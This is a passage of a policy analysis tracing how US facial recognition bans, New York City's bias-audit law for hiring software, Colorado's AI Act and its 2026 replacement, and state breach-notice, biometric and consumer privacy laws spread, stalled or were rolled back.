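| California, 2019 | Police may not use facial recognition with body cameras or their footage | Three-year pause on one use; expired in January 2023 |
| Washington, 2020 | Agencies must test and report on their systems; police generally need a warrant for live identification or ongoing tracking | Use rules |
| Vermont, 2020 | Police may not use it until the legislature authorizes them to; a 2021 exception covers sexual exploitation of children | Ban with an exception |
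| Massachusetts, 2020 | Police generally need a court order and must send searches through designated state agencies or the FBI | Use rules |
| Virginia, 2021 | Local and campus police may not use it without specific approval from the legislature | Partial ban; replaced in 2022 |
| Maine, 2021 | Most government use is illegal, but police may request searches from designated agencies when investigating serious crimes | Ban with exceptions |

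Only Vermont and Maine have kept laws close to the cities' bans, and both allow some police searches. Washington instead passed a law that Microsoft supported and whose sponsor in the state senate worked for the company. The law did not prevent stricter local rules, and in 2021 King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own agencies from using facial recognition.

Massachusetts adopted a weaker rule than the bans that seven of its cities and towns had in place by the time the legislature acted, so the local policy seems to have spread upward only in diluted form. Governor Charlie Baker pushed for exceptions before agreeing to sign the bill, according to The Markup, and argued after the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol that police needed facial recognition for such events. The local bans remained in force alongside the state's rules.

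California's pause was narrow from the start. Assemblymember Phil Ting, its co-sponsor, told Governing that colleagues were interested in the technology and that "we really couldn't get anything more than three years". An attempt to renew it failed by two votes. New Hampshire and Oregon had limited facial recognition with body cameras before California did.

After the state's brief ban expired, its supporters disagreed about what to do next. Ting proposed to let police use facial recognition under restrictions, because he doubted another ban could pass. The ACLU, his former ally, backed a rival bill to ban the technology's use with body cameras through 2034, according to Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*. Neither bill became law, which left the state with no rule, although the bans in San Francisco and Oakland continued.

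Within a year, Virginia replaced its ban on facial recognition with rules for its use. Delegate Lashrecse Aird introduced the 2021 bill after news reports that Norfolk police had used the technology without telling most of the city council. State Senator Ryan McDougle's amendments made the bill stricter, and it passed. Some police departments were surprised to lose a tool they relied on, though a loophole let the state police keep running searches for them.

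The 2022 replacement, sponsored by State Senator Scott Surovell, lets police use the technology for listed purposes, such as identifying suspects, victims and missing people. They may use only algorithms that NIST rates at least 98% accurate across races and genders, and a match alone can't justify an arrest. Surovell said the earlier amendments had not been discussed enough. Some lawmakers had seen the 2021 law as a "timeout", so for them the replacement was the next step rather than a defeat.

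Most proposals for state bans failed. In the 2020 and 2021 sessions, bills to ban or severely limit government use of facial recognition failed in at least 17 states, according to a tally in the trade magazine SDM by the Security Industry Association, an industry group that opposes such bans. California, Maine, Massachusetts and Washington were among those states, but each adopted some other limit.

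This record only loosely fits the research on city and state smoking rules. California and Massachusetts have professional legislatures, and both acted after their own cities did, as the "snowball" pattern would predict. But Vermont and Maine, where legislators work part-time, passed stronger and longer-lasting restrictions. With so few cases, the differences could easily be due to particular sponsors, governors and police departments.

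### New Orleans changes course

By May 2022 the bans were under pressure. *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022) linked this to rising crime and more lobbying by the technology's developers. In the best-known reversal, New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020 and replaced the ban with rules on use in 2022, after homicide reports there had risen 67% in two years. Mayor LaToya Cantrell called the technology a "force-multiplying tool" against dangerous criminals.

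Under the new rules, police could ask a state intelligence center to run a search when investigating any of 47 "significant" crimes, from murder to purse snatching. They could use a match as a lead but not as grounds for an arrest. The city had also considered requiring a judge's approval, but judges refused, saying they didn't understand the technology well enough.

The department told Governing in 2023 that it had received approval for ten searches since the change. Four returned possible matches, and in two cases police identified the person through further or separate investigation and made an arrest or obtained a warrant. The department knew of one false match, which investigators caught before acting on it. These are the department's own figures, and ten searches are far too few to show any effect on crime.

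They also covered only the official route. In May 2025 The Washington Post reported that New Orleans police had spent about two years receiving live alerts from Project NOLA, a private nonprofit that runs cameras across the city. Its software compared passing faces with a watch list and notified officers' phones when it found a match. Supporters of the original ban had feared constant tracking, and the live alerts were much closer to that than a search of one photo after a crime. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the automatic alerts in April 2025 while the department reviewed their legality, and the city council then debated whether to authorize live use.

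### Searches by other agencies

If a city only bans its police from owning facial recognition software, they can still ask someone else to use it for them. EFF has pointed out that many local departments rely on state agencies for searches, so a ban on the software alone might change little. Most of the ordinances therefore also cover information obtained from a search.

Even so, The Markup found that in six of the 17 places it examined, officials said police could still get facial recognition results from elsewhere. Pittsburgh's ordinance expressly exempts databases and technology run by other governments. One council member who voted for it complained that it "does not stop facial recognition". In Madison, Wisconsin, police said they could use results from businesses. In Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief thought results from outside agencies and businesses were allowed, while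 an ACLU lawyer said the ordinance had no such exception.

San Francisco's ban was tested in 2020, when city police circulated a photo of a man suspected of firing a gun and a regional intelligence center replied with a name it had found through facial recognition. The ban does not apply to the center, which is a partnership of federal, state and local agencies. San Francisco police said that several officers had recognized the man before the match arrived. The center's director said that it runs a face search whenever it receives an identification request. If a department knows this when it sends a request, it is hard to call the result unsolicited.

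The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for at least five facial recognition searches since the city's ban, and that police in Austin, Texas, had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighboring department despite their city's restrictions. Nobody knows the full number of such searches, because police reports often don't mention facial recognition. In Miami, which had no ban, even defense lawyers didn't know that police had used it to identify protesters until journalists told them.

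The bans may still have had some effect, because asking another agency takes more effort than opening an app, and a department that does so risks a scandal or a lawsuit. The reported numbers are also small. But these cases show that a city's ban depends on the rules of every agency its police work with, which gives the ban's supporters a reason to seek state and federal limits.

### Why Congress did not act

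In 2019 a federal limit on facial recognition looked possible. House hearings that year showed bipartisan support for temporary limits on police use, according to VentureBeat's *Boston suburb bans facial recognition software*. In July, Democrat Pramila Jayapal and Republican Mark Meadows proposed an amendment requiring the government to disclose more about its use of face surveillance. In *Oakland Approves Face Recognition Surveillance Ban*, the ACLU welcomed the amendment as a first step.

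In June 2020, Senator Ed Markey, Representative Jayapal and other Democrats introduced the main federal bill, the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which they reintroduced in 2021 and 2023. It would have barred federal agencies from using facial recognition until Congress passed a law allowing it. States and cities that did not adopt similar limits for their own police would have lost certain federal grants. Congress had used the same kind of pressure to raise drinking ages. States and cities could still have passed stricter laws of their own.

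None of the three versions reached a committee vote. The 2019 agreement on temporary limits and disclosure did not extend to halting all federal use and threatening police funding. No Republican sponsored the bills, and Elijah Cummings, the Democratic chairman of the committee that held the hearings, had died in October 2019. The January 6 attack then gave supporters of the technology a prominent example of its use. By 2023 Republicans controlled the House. It is hard to say which of these factors mattered most, because a bill that never gets a vote leaves little evidence of why members opposed it.

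Without a federal law, city bans apply only to the city's own workforce. San Francisco's ban does not affect federal agencies, and neither does Boston's, as Jarmanning (2020) noted when it passed. A bolder ordinance would not have changed this, because under the Supremacy Clause states and cities can't regulate the federal government's own operations unless Congress lets them. A city therefore can't stop federal agents from carrying out a face search on its streets, though it can refuse to let its own officers help.

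That limit became much more visible in 2025. The news site 404 Media reported in June that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had given its agents an app called Mobile Fortify, which lets them point a phone at someone's face and search government databases for a match. In January 2026, The New York Times reported that federal immigration agents were using facial recognition in Minneapolis, nearly five years after the city banned its own police from doing so. In February, Markey and other Democrats introduced a narrower bill aimed at the immigration agencies.

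### Why the spread stopped

Crime is the most common explanation. It fits New Orleans well, since the mayor and police cited violent crime as their reason for changing the rules, but it fits the national pattern less well. Proposed state bans were already failing in 2020 and 2021, before most of the reversals, and cities did not return to passing bans after homicides began falling sharply across the country in 2023. Rising crime probably helped undo some bans, but it doesn't explain why so few states adopted one.

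Better accuracy weakened one of the main arguments for a ban. Portland's mayor, Ted Wheeler, defended the city's ordinances as necessary "until we see more responsible development" of the technology, which implies the ordinances could become unnecessary. Virginia wrote this reasoning into law with its 98% accuracy standard. But many supporters of bans would oppose a perfectly accurate system even more strongly, because it would be better at tracking people. Accuracy gains are therefore more likely to have persuaded undecided legislators than the people who campaigned for bans.

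Opposition from police and industry is harder to measure, but it explains a difference between cities and states that crime and accuracy don't. Boston's ban took away nothing its police were using, and Somerville acted before its police had adopted the technology. A statewide ban would take the tool away from agencies that already depend on it. Fight for the Future found at least one state police agency using facial recognition in each of 16 states. Those agencies can describe cases they solved with it, and legislators hear from them directly. On this view, a ban is easiest to pass before many government agencies use a technology, and city councils had more chances to do that than legislatures did.

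These pressures partly caused the shift to use rules, which in turn contributed to the stall. Once Washington, Massachusetts and Virginia had written detailed rules, legislators worried about facial recognition no longer had to choose between a ban and nothing. Use rules also split the coalition behind the bans, as the dispute between Ting and the ACLU showed. Industry groups promoted use rules as the reasonable alternative, while Governing quotes an EFF lawyer arguing that no set of safeguards could remove the danger. Of the four explanations, existing police use and the availability of a milder rule best account for what the states did, while crime best accounts for the timing of the reversals.

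## Rules on automated decisions: New York City's hiring law and Colorado's repealed AI Act

Employers, lenders, landlords and government agencies use software to score or rank the people who apply to them. Laws about these automated decisions usually require whoever uses the software to test it for bias, tell people about it, or let them challenge the result, and rarely ban it outright. In 2021 New York City enacted the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and in 2024 Colorado enacted the first broad state law on AI. Unlike the facial recognition bans, which mostly applied to city departments, these laws covered private companies that already relied on the technology. Few employers have published the audits that New York City's law calls for, and Colorado replaced its law before it took effect.

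### New York's task force on city algorithms

In August 2017, New York City Council member James Vacca introduced a bill that would have required city agencies to publish the source code of algorithms they used in policing, imposing penalties and targeting services, and to let the public test the systems. AI Now Institute's *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019) describes how the bill was narrowed after city officials objected that it might not be feasible, would create security risks, and could let people game the systems. A later draft replaced the source code requirement with a public list of systems and added a task force. The final version kept only the task force, and the council passed it 47–0 that December.

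The task force had trouble defining its subject. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) noted that the law's definition of an automated decision system could cover a spreadsheet that adds up a column. The city also declined to give members a list of the systems its agencies used. In April 2019, nearly a year after Mayor Bill de Blasio announced the members, the chairs admitted that the group had not reviewed any city systems. Its final report recommended a central office to guide agencies, but the city did not have to follow the advice. De Blasio created the post of algorithms officer by executive order.

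*Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) predicted that other cities would soon adopt similar laws or recommendations. In June 2019 a New York state senator proposed a statewide task force on AI in government. Langehennig and Roney's count shows that task forces did become common in state AI bills, though many sponsors may have had no interest in New York's example. Vacca's original demand for source code did not spread in the same way.

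### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

The city council turned to private employers next. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to screen job candidates, or employees up for promotion, with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

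The audit centers on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group the tool selects most often. Part of a worked example from the city's rules appears below.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
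| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

For Black applicants, the ratio is 170/390 divided by 412/797, or about 0.84. Auditors and lawyers often compare such ratios with 0.8, because federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it or any other pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the city's law, although it might face a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

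When a tool scores candidates without selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity if the employer interviews only the top tenth of candidates, because two groups could have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top tenth.

Auditors must also calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race. In the city's example, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected 7 of these 17 women, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. These women make up less than 1%, so a real audit could omit the only ratio below 0.8.

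The city narrowed the law further when it wrote the rules. The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gave a résumé score 30% of the weight, an interview 40% and work history 30%, the law would not cover the score, even if hundreds of people lost the job because of it. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that industry lobbying shaped this definition. The city also delayed enforcement twice, from January to July 2023.

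### Few published audits and little enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in the fall of 2023. Each search lasted up to 30 minutes, as long as a determined job seeker might spend. The researchers confirmed audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audits.

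These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without an audit might not use such a tool, might use one that falls outside the narrow definition, or might be violating the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere, which is the opposite of the "California effect," in which a company follows a strict jurisdiction's rule everywhere.

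The audits that employers did post looked favorable, with only 9 of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Employers may have published selectively, because a bad ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, while failing to post an audit risks a modest fine. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This may not conflict with the earlier result, because an audit usually contains many ratios and a single one below 0.8 puts it in the 53%.

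The larger problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x more applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate lies between:

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

The city's worked example has 250 applicants of unknown race or sex. If all of them were Black, the impact ratio for Black applicants, given as 0.84, could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. Under this assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues accept is extreme, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones.

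The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. Its commissioner told the council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the work and had seen few complaints (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

A state audit suggests one reason for the lack of complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the audit, which the New York State Comptroller released in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department agreed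 to most of the recommended changes, so enforcement may improve. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, eight years after the city created its first task force on algorithms.

Two state bills that would have copied the city's audit requirement died when their legislative sessions ended. A New Jersey bill introduced in 2022 would have barred the sale of hiring tools without a recent bias audit, and a New York State bill introduced in 2023 would have required yearly tests for disparate impact. Shipan and Volden's smoking research would have predicted a snowball effect in New York, because the state's legislature is one of the most professional in the country and the city holds more than two-fifths of the state's population.

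Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, require employers to give notice when they use AI and prohibit discriminatory uses of it, according to Nelson Mullins (2026). *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for protected traits. Illinois does not require a bias audit.

### What Colorado enacted in 2024

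Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 17, 2024, covered far more than hiring. It applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that were a substantial factor in important decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and some other services. The law distinguished developers, who make such systems, from deployers, who use them. If a landlord screened tenants with a software company's AI, the company would be the developer and the landlord the deployer.

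Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination," which included unintended unequal effects on a protected group. Deployers also had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact at least once a year, and explain decisions that went against someone. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so people harmed by a violation could not sue under it.

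Polis signed the bill despite expressing "reservations," according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). In his signing letter, he worried about the burden on the industry and a patchwork of state laws, and asked legislators to revise the act before it took effect. In June 2024, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, jointly promised revisions.

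Legislators then failed twice to agree on changes to Colorado's AI Act. A rewrite did not pass in the 2025 regular session. Governor Polis called a special session that August, partly to try again, but negotiators could not agree on how to divide liability between developers and deployers. Legislators instead delayed the effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and left the act's duties unchanged.

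### The lawsuit and the stay

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists four constitutional claims:

- **Free speech.** xAI argued that the act would push developers toward the state's preferred positions on contested subjects and force them to make disclosures about bias.
- **Interstate commerce.** The act reached work done entirely outside Colorado. xAI has its headquarters in California and no Colorado office, as Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* notes.
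- **Vagueness.** xAI said that companies could not tell what key terms meant.
- **Equal protection.** The act exempted AI used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI called this a racial double standard, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

A 2023 Supreme Court ruling was an obstacle to the commerce claim. The Court upheld a California law on pork sales even though the law mostly affected farmers in other states.

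The U.S. Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports the department's argument that the act violated equal protection by requiring developers to discriminate by race, sex and religion. Under this argument, a company trying to avoid unequal results may have to treat groups differently. According to Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, this was the first time federal authorities had joined a suit against a state AI law.

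Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the deadlines in the case, and a magistrate judge agreed on April 27. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order ruled out penalties for any violation up to 14 days after a decision on xAI's request for an injunction. HR Dive reported that xAI had until 28 days after Colorado adopted new rules or a new law to make that request. The legislature replaced the act before any judge ruled on the constitutional claims.

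### The 2026 replacement

Legislators took up the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1 and passed it on May 12, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*. Polis signed it on May 14. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps several of the disclosures but drops the duties to prevent discrimination.

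| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Run a risk management program | Deployers | Dropped |
| Assess the system's impact every year | Deployers | Dropped |
| Report discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Give deployers documentation | Developers | Kept, with less about discrimination |
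| Tell people before using the system on them | Deployers | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explain a decision that goes against someone | Deployers | Kept; due within 30 days |
| Let the person correct wrong data | Deployers | Kept |
| Offer human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only; usually 60 days to fix a violation, until 2030 |

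Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe human review as new in 2026, but the 2024 act's right to appeal already included it. They also note that the new law does not use the term "high risk" and leaves AI out of its definition of the technology it covers. The new law doesn't weaken the protections against discrimination in Colorado's older civil rights laws. It provides that developers and deployers can be liable under those laws, divides liability between them by their share of fault, and voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. These provisions address the dispute that blocked a deal in 2025.

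The law's definition is broader than New York City's in that it covers any tool whose output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The résumé score with 30% of the weight would therefore probably be covered in Colorado. But insurers, lenders, schools, health care organizations and medical devices get special treatment, and some are largely exempt (Holland & Knight, 2026).

Enforcement may be limited in Colorado too. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, enough for two-fifths of a full-time employee. The attorney general must write detailed rules by January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's suit could still delay that date.

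### Did federal pressure kill the 2024 act?

The timing seems to support this explanation. President Trump had singled out Colorado's law in a December 2025 executive order against state AI regulation, and legislators took up the replacement four days after the stay. Levi and Ghaemmaghami think the state was "likely" responding to these developments. The replacement also removed the discrimination provisions that the Justice Department had objected to.

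But CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that legislators had been working on revisions since 2024, the year the original law was passed. Businesses had objected to the same duties long before the federal government went to court. The federal pressure also fit Polis's own views. EPIC notes that he supported the proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, which Weiser opposed.

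Federal pressure may still have affected when the legislature acted and how much of the law it cut. In August 2025, with a deadline approaching, legislators managed only a delay. In May 2026, facing another deadline, they repealed the main duties with broad support from both parties. By then they faced the executive order and the lawsuit, but they had also had nine more months to negotiate, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. Federal pressure probably made it harder to keep the duties on discrimination, but the claim that it alone ended the law is too strong, because the law already appeared to be in trouble within Colorado.

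### Similar laws in other states

Most similar bills in other states did poorly even before December 2025, which suggests that federal pressure was not the main cause. In early 2025, Virginia's legislature passed a bill close to Colorado's, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it that March. He argued that it would burden businesses and that existing laws already covered discrimination.

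The first draft of Texas's AI bill, in late 2024, also resembled Colorado's act and required reasonable care and impact assessments. The version that Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 was much narrower. It bans building or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone don't prove intent. If a Texas employer's software rejects Black applicants twice as often as white ones, the employer violates this law only if it meant to discriminate, though it could still be liable under federal civil rights law.

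Colorado's bill grew out of a draft by James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator who worked with legislators from many states. His version failed in Connecticut in 2024 and 2025 because Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, opposed it. Connecticut enacted a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026. The law firm Nelson Mullins lists it among the new rules that employers using AI need to follow.

California acted through agencies instead of passing a general statute. In 2025 its privacy agency adopted rules that require businesses to tell people before using automated technology for important decisions, to let them opt out in many cases, and to assess the risks. Before adopting the rules, the agency narrowed them to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions. Separate civil rights rules, in force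 since October 2025, apply California's employment discrimination law to automated tools.

Notice requirements survived most often. New York City, Illinois, Colorado and California all require notice from private employers in at least some cases, while Texas mostly limits the requirement to government agencies and health care. Existing discrimination law still applies to decisions made with software. A broad new duty on private companies to prevent unequal results did not survive in Colorado or Texas, and Virginia's never became law. New York City still requires regular testing through audits, and California does so through risk assessments, but Colorado dropped its testing requirement before any company had to comply.

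## Privacy law: wide spread among states without a federal statute

Congress has passed privacy laws for particular kinds of data, such as medical records, but no general law on what companies may do with personal information. All fifty states require companies to tell people about data breaches, and 23 have general consumer privacy laws. Facial recognition bans and bias audits have not spread as widely. But most states with a general privacy law adopted a version that industry preferred to California's, and very few followed Illinois in letting people sue over the misuse of their fingerprints and faces.

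### Breach notices reach all fifty states

In April 2002, hackers broke into a California state data center and accessed the payroll records of about 265,000 state employees, including the legislators. The employees did not find out for weeks. That year California passed the first state law requiring businesses and state agencies to notify residents when an unauthorized person obtains their unencrypted data, such as a name together with a Social Security number. The law took effect in July 2003.

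Laws requiring companies to notify people of data breaches spread quickly only after a scandal in 2005. ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records, disclosed that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had bought data on about 145,000 people. It first notified only about 35,000 of them, all in California, because no other state required a notice. Attorneys general in other states demanded notices for their residents too, and ChoicePoint then notified people across the country. By the end of that year, more than 20 states had breach laws. South Dakota and Alabama were the last states to pass them, in March 2018.

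Notices sent to Californians made breaches public everywhere, which helped publicize California's law. The law was also easy to copy because a state did not need a new agency or a position on how companies should use data. Few politicians wanted to argue that people should not be told when their data was stolen.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, tested the effect of these laws using identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in states that had just adopted one with changes in states that had not. Their model accounted for lasting differences between states and for national trends. They estimated that a law reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

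That is a modest benefit, and the estimate is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, put the reduction at just under 2%. Most victims never complain to the FTC, and a breach notice may prompt some to do so, which would make the laws look less effective than they are. The study also did not measure whether companies improved their security in ways that prevented other harms.

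Companies soon asked Congress for a single rule. In December 2009 the House passed a bill that would have overridden state breach laws, but the Senate never voted on it. A House committee approved another in 2015. By then 47 states had breach laws, and 47 attorneys general signed a letter asking Congress not to preempt them. Members of Congress also disagreed about whether a company must notify people when it thought the risk of harm was low, and several committees claimed authority over the subject. Because nearly every state already had a law, a federal ceiling would have restricted almost all of them and given most consumers little new protection.

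### Illinois lets people sue

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint. The company's customers did not know who might end up with their prints. The act requires private companies to explain their purpose and get written consent before collecting a fingerprint, face scan or similar identifier, and it forbids them to sell the data.

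The act was unusual because it included a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over violations instead of waiting for the attorney general. They can claim $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one.

In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued a theme park for taking her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass without proper consent. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a person can sue over such a violation without showing any further injury. This made large class actions much easier. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one over software that recognized faces to suggest names for people in photos, and a judge approved the settlement in 2021. About 1.6 million Illinois users filed claims, for payments of at least $345 each.

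Later that year Facebook shut down the feature worldwide and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. The company cited wider public concern and unclear regulation, so the Illinois case was probably only one of its reasons.

The act also reached Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photos from the internet to build a face search tool for police and others. The ACLU sued in 2020, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies nationwide and, for five years, to stop selling access to anyone in Illinois, including state and local police. Police in other states and federal agencies could remain customers. In a separate class action, Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so the settlement a federal judge approved in 2025 gave the people in the photos a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52 million.

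Many of the lawsuits involved employers whose time clocks scanned workers' fingers. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan could count as a new violation. White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers. The court acknowledged the concern about the size of the potential damages and suggested that the legislature review the issue.

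Legislators did so in August 2024 with an amendment that counts repeated scans of the same person by the same method as one violation. A company that negligently scanned 9,500 workers would now owe at most $9.5 million for collecting the prints, or $47.5 million if it acted recklessly. People can still sue under the Illinois law, but damages no longer multiply with each repeated scan, which had made the largest claims possible.

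Texas and Washington also passed laws on biometric data, but left enforcement to their attorneys general. Even so, Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion, more than twice the Illinois settlement. But Texas did not bring its first case under its 2009 law until 2022, whereas in Illinois individuals could sue on their own.

The lawsuits that made the Illinois act effective also discouraged other states from copying it. Small employers were sued as well as technology giants, which gave business groups elsewhere sympathetic examples to present to legislators. In 2024 Vermont's legislature passed a general privacy bill with a limited right to sue, and Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, mainly because of that right, according to Biometric Update's *Vermont governor rejects privacy law that would be among strongest in US*. Scott signed a privacy law without a right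 to sue in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* reports that legislators added a warning that they would consider private suits if the attorney general did not get enough money to enforce the law.

Vermont did allow private suits that same month in a much narrower law on genetic testing companies. Washington had done something similar for health data in 2023. Legislators seem more willing to allow private suits over one sensitive type of data than across the whole economy.

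### California acts to avoid a ballot measure

California's general privacy law began with Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer who paid for a ballot initiative and gathered more than 600,000 signatures. The initiative would have let consumers sue over any violation, and it would have been hard for legislators to amend once voters approved it. Mactaggart offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed an acceptable law first. On June 28, 2018, the last day for withdrawal, the legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act without a dissenting vote, and the governor signed it.

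The act was the lesser risk for companies that had opposed the initiative. It let people find out what data a business held about them, have that data deleted and stop its sale, but it limited private suits to data breaches. The legislature could also amend the act later, and industry groups soon asked for changes.

Mactaggart went back to the voters in 2020. Proposition 24, which won about 56% of the vote, created a dedicated privacy agency and added a right to correct data and limits on the use of sensitive data. Legislators can amend the law by a simple majority only if the changes further its privacy goals, and they need the voters' consent to weaken it. This protects the law from lobbying in Sacramento, but it does not bind Congress.

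### The bill that lost at home and spread elsewhere

The California act started a wave of state laws, but they did not copy its text. In *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, Francis (2025) traces nearly all of them to a bill that Washington State legislators introduced in 2019 but never passed, mainly because they disagreed about private suits. Virginia enacted a version in March 2021 that did not allow private suits. Reuters later reported that Amazon had drafted the Virginia bill.

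Francis suggests two reasons why other states preferred this text. California's law was hard to copy because it kept changing through amendments, regulations and a second initiative, and lobbyists promoted the Washington text in one state after another. Many legislatures have few staff, so a short, stable bill that business groups would accept was much easier to pass than California's.

The table below compares the two models, drawing on Francis and on ITIF's *The State of Privacy* (2026), a report from a think tank that wants one federal standard.

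| | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces the law | A privacy agency and the attorney general | The attorney general |
| Private suits | Only over breaches caused by poor security; $100 to $750 per person, or actual losses | None |
| Chance to fix a violation and avoid penalties | At the regulators' discretion | Guaranteed, 30 days |
| Opting out of data sales | Company by company, or through one browser signal that all must honor | Company by company |
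| What counts as a sale | An exchange for money or anything else of value | An exchange for money |
| Sensitive data, such as health or religion | Companies may use it until a person objects | Companies need consent first |
| Employees' data | Covered | Excluded |

Enforcement differs greatly among states. If poor security exposes the sensitive data of a million Californians, the company could owe them between $100 million and $750 million. Virginia's privacy act does not let Virginians sue, and a company that ignores their opt-out requests can avoid a penalty by fixing the problem within 30 days of a warning.

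California and Virginia both let people refuse the sale of their data. A Californian can do this by turning on one browser setting, while a Virginian has to ask each company separately, and hundreds may hold the data. Virginia is stricter about sensitive data, however, because companies must ask permission first.

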